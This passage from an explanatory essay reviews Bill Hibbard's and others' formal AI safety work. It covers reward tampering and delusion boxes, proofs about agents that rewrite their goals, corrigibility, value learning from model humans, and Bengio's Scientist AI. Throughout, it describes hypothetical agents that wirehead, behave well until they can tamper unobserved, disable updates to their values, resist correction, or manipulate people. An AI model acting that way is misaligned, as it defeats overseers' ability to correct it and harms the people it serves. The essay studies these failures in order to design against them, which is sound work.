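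Here $P(u)$ is the probability the agent currently assigns to each utility function $u$. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't choose an action to make its beliefs more convenient. Everitt and Hutter compared this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change your belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

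A small simulation tested the idea with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a delusion that gave it the maximum reward of 3. The safeguard restricted the other agent to permitted actions, which included no delusions under most settings.

This design has an advantage over Hibbard's because it doesn't require anyone to find John Smith inside the model. But the designer has to give the agent initial beliefs about utility functions that agree with its predictions of honest rewards, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do that robustly. Their theorem also covers only one action and one reward. The rule still permits some delusions, such as a sensor that always reads 0 in the chess example, although the agent has no incentive to choose them.

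### Rewards based on beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues extended the analysis to agents that act many times. They separated tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives, and classed the delusion box as the second kind. To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, they drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward.

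In one of their examples, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. It earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area and loses reward for each rock. It can also add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the reward depends on the latest observation, the agent's best plan is to cover its whole view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

In their version of Hibbard's solution, the reward depends instead on the agent's *belief state*, its internal summary of what it has seen and done. The agent begins with an accurate view, and it can remove the fake diamonds later. A model that predicts future observations therefore has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, and a reward function could use that information.

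This creates a new problem if the agent keeps learning. Suppose its model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function uses the number on the left. If an update to the model reverses the order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the reward function will encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its model as it is, even if that means learning nothing more. Everitt and colleagues avoided the problem by having the agent plan as if it will always act on its current model, so it has no incentive to influence later versions. The formulas in Hibbard's book also evaluate every possible future using the current model.

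The solution works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets, which is the John Smith problem again. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Everitt and colleagues concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, agents built on their principles have no incentive to tamper with their rewards. They left open the problem that such an agent may have been given a bad reward function to begin with.

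### More recent work

Theorists have since strengthened the case against plain reinforcement learning. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates in software an agent that takes control of its own reward signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an ideal reward-maximizer will rewire its reward whenever it can, even if it sees only part of its world. The proof is short because most of the argument is in its assumption that rewiring yields more than any genuine reward.

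*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if people would shut down an agent they caught tampering, the agent has a reason to behave well until it is powerful enough to tamper without being shut down. Good behavior before then would therefore be weak evidence that its design had solved the problem.

Hibbard's alternative has received less attention. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists his 2012 paper among several early suggestions for giving AIXI a different utility function. It also presents what seems to be the first rigorous treatment of a general class of such functions. Africa and Ting classify wireheading as one kind of reward hacking and stress that the remedies differ. A model-based utility function might stop an agent from faking its observations, but it would not correct a badly chosen goal.

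All of this work concerns what the agent itself sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies whether an AI assistant would interfere with what a person sees. According to a classic theorem, a single decision-maker can't expect to do worse by receiving free information. But the paper proves that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person it helps must sometimes block that person's observations. It may do so to convey something only it knows, or to learn what the person prefers from how they choose. It may also hide information from someone who makes more mistakes when given all of it. So an agent with no reason to deceive itself could still have a reason to interfere with what a person sees.

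## Would the machine rewrite its own goals?

Near the end of *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard considered whether an agent might rewrite its own goals, which could bring back the self-delusion he had just designed out. A robot whose utility function counts the dinners Ann eats gains nothing by taping a photograph over its camera. But if it can edit its own program, it could replace that function with one that always returns 1.

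### The 2012 proof

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action after each history. Hibbard let every choice include the policy that the agent will use from then on:

$$\pi(h) = \langle a', \pi' \rangle$$

After the history $h$, the policy $\pi$ takes the action $a'$ and hands over to $\pi'$, which may be $\pi$ again. An agent with a different utility function would choose differently, so rewriting the utility function counts as a change of policy. The value of a policy is

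$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha') \qquad\qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

These are the earlier planning equations, with a policy in place of the best next action. The agent uses its current function $u$ to score every future, including those in which it has adopted other goals. The best self-modifying agent, $\pi^*$, chooses the action and successor that together have the highest value.

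Hibbard proved that $\pi^*$ always chooses itself as its successor. Suppose instead that after some history $h$ it takes the action $a'$ and switches to another policy, $\pi'$. It switches only for a strict gain, so

$$v(\pi', ha') > v(\pi^*, ha')$$

Both sides average over the same possible observations with the same probabilities, so $\pi'$ must be worth more after at least one observation $o$. Call the history at that point $h'$. Both policies' values at $h'$ include the same utility, $u(h')$, and the same discount rate. Once these cancel, the action and successor that $\pi'$ chooses at $h'$ must be worth more than those that $\pi^*$ chooses. But $\pi^*$ by definition chooses the most valuable pair, so the supposition is false, and the old policy would already have made any improvement that a new policy could make later.

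One of the proof's three assumptions is a constant discount rate, without which an agent can disagree with its later self. Suppose the robot always multiplies the next evening's utility by 0.5 and the following evening's by 0.45. Serving cake tomorrow would give a utility of 1 that evening and 0 the next, while soup would give 0.6 on both. Tonight, the robot values cake at 0.5 and soup at 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.57, so it wants to serve soup tomorrow. Tomorrow, it will value cake at 1 and soup at 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so it will serve cake. It would therefore gain, by tonight's values, from rewriting itself tonight to make sure it serves soup.

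Hibbard also assumed that nothing in the environment can read or change the agent's program. If Ann's landlord inspected the program and removed any robot that valued cake, the robot might serve more dinners by deleting cake from its goals. The probabilities on the two sides of the inequality would then differ, and the argument would fail.

Finally, the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. Hibbard thought this reasonable because there is no point in changing policy without a gain. When he restated the proof in his 2015 book, he added that the agent must have enough computing power to calculate all these values.

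Hibbard exempted predictions from this result, so an agent can still improve them even though they affect its policy. An agent can't use its current world model to judge whether another would be better, because it expects its current predictions to come true. Instead, it has to check which model fits its history. Its design requires this check whether or not the agent expects to gain from it.

### Provers and mortal agents

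In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, without mathematics, that sufficiently intelligent systems will protect their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. Hibbard's proof formalizes this argument.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function. It must first prove that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, as measured by its current utility function. Hibbard's agent also requires a strict gain, but it compares values directly, without needing a proof.

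This spares it some difficulties with self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examined agents that must justify their rewrites by formal logic. One simple approach lets an agent put off an important task forever, because each version can rely on a proof that a later version will do it. Another prevents the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

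In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard argued that agents could avoid such problems by reasoning only about finite sets, about which a program could in principle answer every question. He thought inaccurate world models and limited memory and speed were more serious problems.

Hibbard's proof shows only that an agent won't change its own goals. It doesn't cover what Ring and Orseau called *mortality*, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code, as in their simpleton example. An agent whose code can be rewritten this way still has a reason to protect it from people.

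### How an agent judges its future self

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that whether an agent would rewrite its goals depends on how it evaluates its own future. The agent can score the future with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It also may or may not take into account that a rewrite will change its behavior.

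Suppose that cooking earns the robot 0.5 every evening indefinitely, at a discount rate of 0.9. It can cook tonight and also rewrite its utility function to return 1 always, after which it will never bother to cook again. The two options are worth different amounts to the three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues defined:

| Agent | Scores the future with | Foresees its changed behavior | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of rewriting |
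|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new function | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present function | No | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present function | Yes | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its own utility function. In an example from the paper, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure nobody changes the function back.

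The ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting its goals because it assumes that it will go on cooking afterward. It won't seek out new goals, but it has no reason to avoid them and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent leaves its goals alone because it predicts that nobody would cook for Ann after a rewrite.

Hibbard's value equations are realistic, but Everitt and colleagues pointed out that he could have proved more. He had shown that at least one of the best policies never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent rates rewriting itself and leaving itself alone equally, so only a rule of changing for a strict gain stops it from doing so.

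A stronger theorem shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, it will only ever switch to policies that behave just as well by its original utility function, no matter how it breaks ties. Hibbard's assumption about strict gains is therefore unnecessary, and dropping it lets the agent make useful changes, such as speeding up its code. The theorem still requires the agent to know what each rewrite would do, and it covers only the situations that the agent reaches.

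Neither proof depends on whether the goals are good. Hibbard noted that his result isn't specific to model-based utility functions, so a realistic robot whose utility function is the smile score will keep that function and still tape up the photograph.

### Goals that ought to change

Hibbard wanted his agent's utility function to change over time. The agent computes the function from its world model, so every improvement in the model changes the function. People's values also change, and he thought it would be a catastrophe if machines enforced the values of an earlier time.

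In the 2015 book, Hibbard therefore built regular updates into the agent's definition. He noted that the proof doesn't rule out these updates, because it covers only changes the agent chooses. But an agent can still interfere with updates it doesn't choose.

Suppose the robot's present function is the share of dinners that Ann eats, which is 0.6. From tomorrow, an update will make it care about her vitamins instead, and she will eat only 0.3 of what it cooks. The robot could spend tonight disabling the update, in which case Ann gets no dinner. By its present function, at a discount rate of 0.9, the two choices are worth:

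$$\text{accept} = 0.6 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.3 \qquad\qquad \text{disable} = 0 + 9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$$

So the robot disables the update. Hibbard called this an "inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition". His term also covers an agent whose designers told it to maximize utility within constraints, since it would gain by removing them.

His 2012 design has the same problem when it switches from the training function to the mature one. A knowledge-seeking learner that foresees the switch has a reason to prevent it, because it will stop seeking knowledge afterwards. Everitt and colleagues added that realistic agents may also stop themselves from exploring, and will resist designers who try to correct a badly written utility function. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with such corrections despite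 its incentive to resist.

An agent resists an update to its function only if it can foresee how the update will change its behavior. Hibbard's equations have his acting agent plan as if it will always choose the best action by its current function, so it is what Everitt and colleagues call an ignorant agent. It would not resist the update, but it might dismantle the equipment that delivers the update if it needed the parts.

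Armstrong called the conflict between learning new values and following current ones *motivated value selection*. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Under its current values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for a score of 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking the cake or causing the deaths, for an average score of 1, so it doesn't ask.

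Armstrong's first correction is to have the agent judge each outcome by the values it will hold once it has the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But if it can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it deliberately avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would strongly prefer to ask when it expected the same answer.

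His other solution compensates the agent for the change. When its function changes from $u$ to $v$, its new utility is

$$v - E(v \mid \text{update}) + E(u \mid \text{no update})$$

The agent loses the value it expected under the new function and receives the value it would have expected under the old one. For the robot, accepting the update is now worth 0.6 tonight plus the 5.4 it would have received from tomorrow on, or 6 in total. Disabling the update is still worth 5.4, so the robot cooks dinner and accepts the update.

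Armstrong acknowledged that this produces only indifference. The agent might not maintain the equipment that updates it, and it could build other machines that lack it. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

### Agents that learn a model of themselves

Hibbard's own solution grew out of a different problem, limited computing power. Looking ahead through every possible future takes a lot of computation, so a real agent has to approximate, and it could approximate better on a larger computer. But it can't use its small computer to work out what it would decide on a large one.

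The machine could still learn from experience that larger computers help. Hibbard gave the example of chess programs, whose strength depends on how many moves ahead they search. Someone who knows this relationship can predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

His *self-modeling agent* looks back over its history and works out how much utility followed each of its actions. At time $t$, the value of the action it took at step $i$ is

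$$\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

The numerator is the sum of discounted utility since the action. Dividing by the denominator scales this sum up to estimate what it would be over an endless record. The agent adds these values to its history and looks for the program that best explains the combined record, just as it does when learning about the world. It then uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action, and chooses the action with the highest value. If utility has usually risen after the agent added a processor, it can predict that adding another will help, without simulating what it would do with one.

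These values are unreliable for recent actions, because the robot needs a fairly long record to identify a mistake. Suppose it serves a cake that scores 1, and the next two evenings score 0. At a discount rate of 0.9, the cake's value is 1/0.1 = 10 on the first evening, 1/0.19 = 5.3 on the second and 1/0.271 = 3.7 on the third. Soup that scores 0.5 every evening has a value of 5 throughout, so the cake rates higher than the soup until the third evening.

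The design also risks being circular. The agent computes its utility function from its model, but the model has to predict values that depend on the utility function. Hibbard avoided this by computing the utility function from a model that the agent had learned at an earlier step.

Hibbard (2015) explained in an e-mail to Benja Fallenstein how self-modeling was supposed to remove the inconsistency. The agent learns a single function that predicts the value of a proposed action from the agent's history. It can learn any part of its own definition, including how its model and utility function change over time. It would learn to expect these changes instead of planning as if its present goals were permanent.

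In the book, the agent scores each past action using its model and people's values as they were just before that action. Hibbard considered scoring all the actions by one recent set of values, but the agent would then learn to treat values as fixed while its definition kept changing them, and it might try to stop the changes. The agent can also choose at random when experience shows that this helps, so that a more powerful rival can't always predict what it will do.

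An agent can't learn the effects of changing itself until it has done so. Hibbard therefore proposed a three-stage architecture. First, an agent observes the world and learns a model of it without acting. The self-modeling agent then takes over, and its designers put it through self-improvements, random choices, damage and acts of self-protection so that it learns how each affects its utility. After this training, it can choose such actions itself. In his short description, Hibbard doesn't explain how designers could safely train an agent this way when it is already acting in the world.

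### Does self-modeling remove the conflict?

It does remove the inconsistency as Hibbard defined it, in that the agent's updates no longer contradict what it learns about its own values. But the agent still seems to have a motive to block an update, because it scores all of an action's effects, however long they last, by the values it held just before acting. If the robot disables tomorrow's update tonight, it will score the result by tonight's values, which again gives 5.4 for disabling the update and 3.3 for accepting it. Once the robot has learned from its record to predict this, it will prefer to disable the update, as a realistic agent would by planning.

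Hibbard's reliance on human values may reduce the problem. In his full design, the scores come from models of how people would rate possible futures. Ann might give a high rating to an evening when her future self enjoys a dish she dislikes now. If people want machines to respect their future wishes, their present values already favor the updates.

A more promising idea in the book is to use one permanent utility function that scores each moment by what people value just before it. The function stays the same even when a change in people's values changes what it measures. Hibbard similarly observed that the weighted sum of candidate functions in Dewey's value learner is a single, unchanging function.

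Suppose Ann's tastes are about to change. The robot will satisfy her new tastes at 0.6 an evening if it keeps learning and at 0.3 if it stops. Spending tonight disabling the updates would be worth 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, while cooking as usual would be worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.6 = 6. The robot would therefore choose to keep learning, and the 2012 proof now implies that it won't disable the updates. But a robot with this function could also gain by giving Ann tastes that are easier to satisfy, so Hibbard added a condition to penalize such changes.

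The proof covers an agent with this function only if the agent has unlimited computing power. Hibbard accepted that the proof does not extend to the self-modeling agent, which violates the proof's assumptions in four ways. The self-modeling agent only approximates the best action, learns values from experience instead of following its policy forward through possible futures, sometimes acts at random, and has hardware that others can tamper with.

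He suggested instead that designers leave direct changes to the program off the agent's list of possible actions. He also suggested giving the agent tools to check that new hardware and faster code work correctly, but not forcing it to use them, because that would be one more rule it might have reason to remove. He advised against building in self-protection, in case the agent treats people as threats and disables them.

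Hibbard recognized that such a list can't exclude every indirect route. The agent could build another machine to operate on the agent's own program, so the only real safeguard is for the agent to have no motive to do so. He had no proof that it would lack such a motive, and he still doubted, as he had in 2008, that a proof was possible. He proposed that designers estimate the probability of failure and try to reduce it. He also admitted that his design had become so complex that it was likely to contain errors.

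## How were human values to be learned, if not from smiles?

Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its goals applies to bad goals as well as good ones, so he still needed a way to give the agent good ones. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), he described this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because only a powerful AI can learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI is not safe until it knows them.

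Hibbard didn't think people could solve the problem by writing their values down. He based this on a survey of psychology by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and Louie Helm. In one experiment they described, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face they preferred. They sometimes then handed a man the photograph he hadn't chosen, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it.

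Hibbard compared learning human values to automatic translation. Programs that followed linguists' rules had translated poorly because language has too many special cases. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of real language did better, and he expected statistical learning to work better for values too.

### An agent that only watches

Hibbard divided the work between two agents. The first only learns a model of the world. It has no planning equations and uses the rule by which Hibbard's agents already chose a model, scoring each program $q$ by $P(h_0 \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where $h_0$ is the history up to a time that the designers choose. It then reports the program with the highest score. If that program is accurate, it will contain a representation of each person in the history, called a *model human*. The second agent then takes over and can question the model humans before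 it acts.

A history in which machines did nothing wouldn't show how people respond to them. Hibbard therefore added a large number of *surrogate agents*, which act while the first agent watches. Each surrogate talks to one person and has no contact with the others. Hibbard explained this isolation in his 2015 book with the example of an imaginary company, Omniscience, that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. All the companions connect to one server, which learns how ideas spread and how to steer politics, things a surrogate can't learn from knowing only one person.

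The chicken-and-egg problem partly returns, because the paper calls for "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" without explaining how to make them safe. A surrogate could flatter or bully the one person it knows. A billion copies of the same program could also push everybody in the same direction without communicating, and the first agent would then learn values that the surrogates had helped to create. Modern chatbots could hold the conversations, but one model serves millions of people, which Hibbard wanted to avoid.

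The history would also show only how people behave around machines of roughly human ability. The second agent is supposed to be far more capable, so its model may be least reliable at predicting how people will respond to the agent itself, which is the prediction it most needs.

Hibbard admitted that the design is very intrusive, since the first agent has to observe everyone whose values it learns. He suggested a contract in which people consent to the modeling and in return have their values count in the machine's decisions.

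### Would the first agent misreport?

Hibbard proved that his first agent has no reason to distort its report to influence the people who will act on it. The agent maximizes only the score $P(h_0 \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, which depends on the program and the history. The history is complete before the agent computes any scores, so its report cannot change them.

In the earlier example of three evenings with Ann, the fair-coin program scored 0.25 and its rival 0.128. Even if reporting the rival would persuade the designers to give the agent a larger computer, the rival's score would still be 0.128, because the three evenings have already happened. Hibbard added that the agent makes no predictions, so it can't foresee what anyone will do with its report.

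Hibbard acknowledged that the result may seem obvious, and it follows almost directly from how he defined the agent, but it rules out a real danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a machine built only to answer questions could still influence the world through the people who use its answers. If it were maximizing the long-term accuracy of its predictions, it might try to make the world more predictable. Hibbard's first agent is not scored on future accuracy, so it has no such incentive.

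The proof doesn't cover what the surrogates do, or what people do with the report. An accurate model of every person in a society would be very useful to a would-be dictator, and the proof gives some assurance that the model will be as accurate as the evidence allows. Hibbard recognized this kind of danger, and ended the paper by warning that advanced AI would probably become a tool in military and economic competition, which he considered a greater threat than unintended behavior.

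The proof also assumes that the agent does nothing but search for the best program. Since an exact search is impractical, a real first agent would need an approximate method, such as training a neural network. Designers would then have to show that the trained network has no aims beyond fitting the history.

Even an exact search could select a program that contains something with hidden goals. *Superintelligent Agents* argues that this is unlikely, because instructions for pursuing a goal make a program longer. If they add ten bits, a prior that halves with every bit makes the program 1,024 times less probable. In Hibbard's 2012 paper, each extra bit divides the prior by four, so ten bits make the program about a million times less probable. This penalty is reassuring only if the extra bits don't help to explain the history. They may help, because people have goals, and a program that predicts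 people well has to represent those goals somehow.

### Asking the model humans

In April 2012 Hibbard and Muehlhauser began exchanging messages, which they published as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser answered that "capability does not imply motivation" and compared getting the first superintelligence to maximize human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

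Yudkowsky had raised the same objection to the smile recognizer, and the second agent answers it much better than Hibbard did in 2006. Its utility function consists of the ratings that modeled humans give to possible futures, so what the agent learns about people's values directly affects what it tries to achieve.

Suppose the kitchen robot is the second agent and is considering a possible evening. It shows the evening to its model of Ann as an interactive scene that she can explore, and asks her to rate it from 0 to 1. The model involves chance, so she might give different answers. The robot averages them:

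$$u_d = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'')\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'')}$$

Here $d$ is the person, each $z''$ is a way the conversation could go that ends with a rating in a reasonable time, and $w(z'')$ is the rating. If the model of Ann answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, 0.5 with probability 0.2, and otherwise fails to answer, her rating is (0.48 + 0.10)/0.8 = 0.725. Parents or guardians rate futures for young children. In the final version of the design, the present Ann rates the futures, because the machine might have altered the future Ann.

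This method can cover many situations that Ann would never think of when listing her values. But a rating isn't quite the same as a value. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes between what people would want on reflection and the procedures that stand in for it, such as a very accurate model of whether people approve of a described outcome. Model Ann might explore a clean kitchen full of smiling relatives and rate it without checking whether any of them can leave the house.

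Hibbard acknowledged that she would be looking at the future instead of living in it. He thought people would still, on the whole, give low ratings to catastrophes they could see. That is plausible for a random sample of futures, but the second agent searches for the futures with the highest ratings, and these are more likely than most to include some that only look good.

### Combining the ratings

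The second agent serves many people, so it has to combine their ratings into one number. Hibbard used an average:

$$u_0 = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} f(u_d)$$

$D$ is a list of people, which the designers compile at the start. The function $f$ always rises, but it rises more slowly at higher ratings, so that helping people who are badly off counts for more. The square root behaves this way for any rating above 0. Suppose $f$ is the square root and the agent serves two people, whose ratings are 0.04 and 0.81:

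| Change | Change in $f$ | Gain in the average |
|---|---|---|
| First person, 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Second person, 0.81 to 0.86 | 0.9 to about 0.927 | about 0.014 |

The same improvement is worth more than three and a half times as much for the person who is worse off. Hibbard compared the effect to progressive taxation.

In his book, Hibbard explains why he chose this over the rule he had taken from Rawls in 2005, which was to maximize the lowest rating. He doubted that any society would accept a machine that helped only its least contented member. Rawls had offered his theory of justice as an alternative to maximizing average well-being. He argued that people should choose the rules of their society without knowing their own position in it, and that inequalities should benefit the worst off most.

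He also found that the rule fails when someone dies. If the dead count as 0, the lowest rating is 0 from then on and nothing the agent does can raise it. But if the agent drops dead people from the calculation, it can raise the lowest rating by letting the unhappiest person die. With an average, Hibbard could count the dead as 0 without making everyone else's rating irrelevant.

The function $f$ gives minorities some protection from majorities, though not much. Suppose everyone rates the present at 0.5, and persecuting one person would lower the victim's rating to 0 and raise each persecutor's to 0.6. With a plain average, the agent would support the persecution if at least six people took part. With the square root, it would take eleven. Because $f$ stays between 0 and 1, a large enough majority can always outweigh one victim. The extra weight on unhappiness in the 2008 proposal had the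 same limitation.

Hibbard argued that the general population is probably more trustworthy than a set of rules interpreted by a few judges. He also noted that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery persisted for decades under the US constitution. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he had called group hatred the most difficult issue. He had suggested there that designers might need "semantic surgery" to remove people's wishes to subjugate or exterminate others from the values the machine uses, a step the 2012 paper does not include.

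### Is one person's 0.6 the same as another's?

Hibbard admitted there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's ratings to another's. He assumed that limiting everyone to the same scale would make their ratings comparable enough, and he likened this to "one person, one vote".

Suppose the robot also cooks for Ben. Ann rates fish 0.6 and soup 0.4, while Ben rates fish 0 and soup 1. If we ignore $f$, the average rating is 0.3 for fish and 0.7 for soup, so the robot makes soup, as Ben prefers. He may care more about dinner than Ann does, or he may just use more of the scale. Someone who gives every future the same rating has no influence on the choice.

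The function $f$ makes this problem worse. If two people are equally content but one habitually gives ratings near 0.04 and the other near 0.81, the agent will treat the first as badly off and concentrate on helping them. Hibbard hoped that averaging over many people would also filter out inconsistencies in how individuals assign ratings. That works for errors that differ from person to person, but errors that most people share will remain.

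He was not firmly committed to equal votes either. In an interview published by Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the most intelligent minds may one day use languages that ordinary people can't learn, which could end democracy as we know it. He said a machine that considers each person's values might replace direct democracy, but its design could give some people's values more weight, for example to reward the developers of AI.

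### Could a side effect cause extinction?

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself, eliminate threats and acquire resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi destroys humanity to get more computing power.

Hibbard called such behavior *unintended instrumental actions*. He avoided the more common terms "drives" and "instrumental goals" because his equations contain no motives besides the utility function. An agent takes resources from people only if doing so increases its utility. If its utility depends on how people rate the future, taking resources they need will usually decrease that utility.

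He concluded from this that no unintended instrumental action by the agent would cause human extinction, because "every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction" and the agent's utility function would do the same. He made a similar claim about anything a large majority of people would abhor.

Muehlhauser had already disputed an earlier version, in which Hibbard wrote "maximally negative" instead of "nearly minimal". He objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the status quo, at least if it involved little suffering. For the second point he cited the philosopher David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*. He also questioned whether designers could specify what counts as a human. Hibbard replied that natural selection has given people a strong desire to live, and that a powerful machine could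 offer suffering people better solutions than death. His reply seems adequate on the first two points. The agent averages over everybody, so people who favor extinction would change the result only if they were a large share of humanity, which seems unlikely.

But even if everyone rates extinction at exactly 0, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent maximizes *expected* utility and will accept some risks. Suppose people rate the present at 0.6, and a new technology would permanently raise their ratings to 0.7 but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Ignoring $f$, the agent compares

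$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.63 \qquad \text{with} \qquad 0.6$$

It therefore uses the technology. It would accept any risk below one in seven, or below about 7% if $f$ is the square root.

The people whose values the agent learned might be horrified if it risked extinction for a better future. They could prevent this only by rating both the present and the improved future very close to 1, so that extinction would be vastly worse than either. They have no reason to do so, because the agent asks them only how good a single future is, not what risks they would take to get it. Standard utility theory derives its numbers from choices between gambles. Hibbard conceded that human values don't meet the conditions of that theory, but he didn't consider what this meant for extinction. Designers could reduce the problem by having the agent ask model humans about gambles too.

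The agent can also avoid only the disasters it predicts. Hibbard states this assumption in his book and supports it by arguing that future machines will predict outcomes more accurately than people do.

Muehlhauser also listed futures that people would hate even though humanity survives. People might live in zoos, or lie on the ground attached to drips while machines stimulate their brains' reward systems. Hibbard's claim about abhorrent actions covers these futures if model humans recognize what they are seeing, but not a future that is dreadful for a small minority and pleasant for everyone else.

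### Russell's principles

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Human behavior should be its ultimate source of information about them.

In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compared Russell's book with his own paper. The paper had won a prize for AI safety research, but he said people had largely forgotten it. He was pleased to find the ideas very similar. For example, Russell suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. Hibbard's model humans do much the same, although he preferred interactive scenes to films.

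The two designs differ more over uncertainty than Hibbard suggested. Russell wrote that a machine should always give some probability to every logically possible preference, and Hibbard answered that his agent does this "using Bayesian logic". Hibbard's rule, though, keeps only the most probable program. That program can still give probability to several preferences Ann might have, but if it gives none to a particular preference, the agent won't consider that preference unless it later learns a different model.

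Russell's machines also have a reason to ask before they act, which Hibbard's second agent may lack. Suppose the robot will have to keep or burn Ann's diaries after her death. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting them kept and 0.4 to her wanting them burned, and she would rate the outcome 1 if she got her wish and 0 otherwise. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is to keep them, for an expected rating of 0.6. If it asks, it can do what she wants, for a rating of 1.

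In Hibbard's equations, however, the agent plans with ratings that it has already averaged over what Ann might want now. Keeping the diaries is worth 0.6 in its plan whatever she might answer, so it gains nothing by asking. It would use an answer she volunteered, because it regularly relearns its model. It might also ask if model Ann gave higher ratings to futures in which the robot had consulted her. But uncertainty about her wishes doesn't by itself make the agent cautious, whereas in Russell's approach such uncertainty can even give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

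### Inferring values from behavior

Hibbard himself said that one weakness of his 2012 paper was its failure to mention research on *inverse reinforcement learning*. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this method tries to infer from someone's behavior what reward they are pursuing.

Values are hard to learn from behavior because people make mistakes. If Ann eats cake every evening and is ill every night, she may value cake more than her health, or she may value her health and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate a person's values from how they plan. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it still leaves some wrong explanations that would lead a machine to serve the person very badly. The machine also needs assumptions about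 what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone.

Hibbard's method seems to avoid this by asking model Ann directly. But her rating is also behavior, a prediction of what the real Ann would say if shown that future. Treating it as her value assumes that people's ratings under those conditions reflect what they care about. That assumption is reasonable, and relying on it is simpler than trying to infer values from everything Ann does. But the men who defended photographs they hadn't chosen are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

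### A scientist that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system closely resembling Hibbard's first agent. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. Like Hibbard's agent, it would learn from a fixed set of data and improve only its fit to those data.

Bengio's group took more precautions. Hibbard's agent reports a single program, but the Scientist AI would keep many hypotheses and weigh them by probability, making it less likely to be confidently wrong. It would carry no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This deals with self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. Without this precaution, a machine could choose among several forecasts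 that would each come true if published, and so choose the result.

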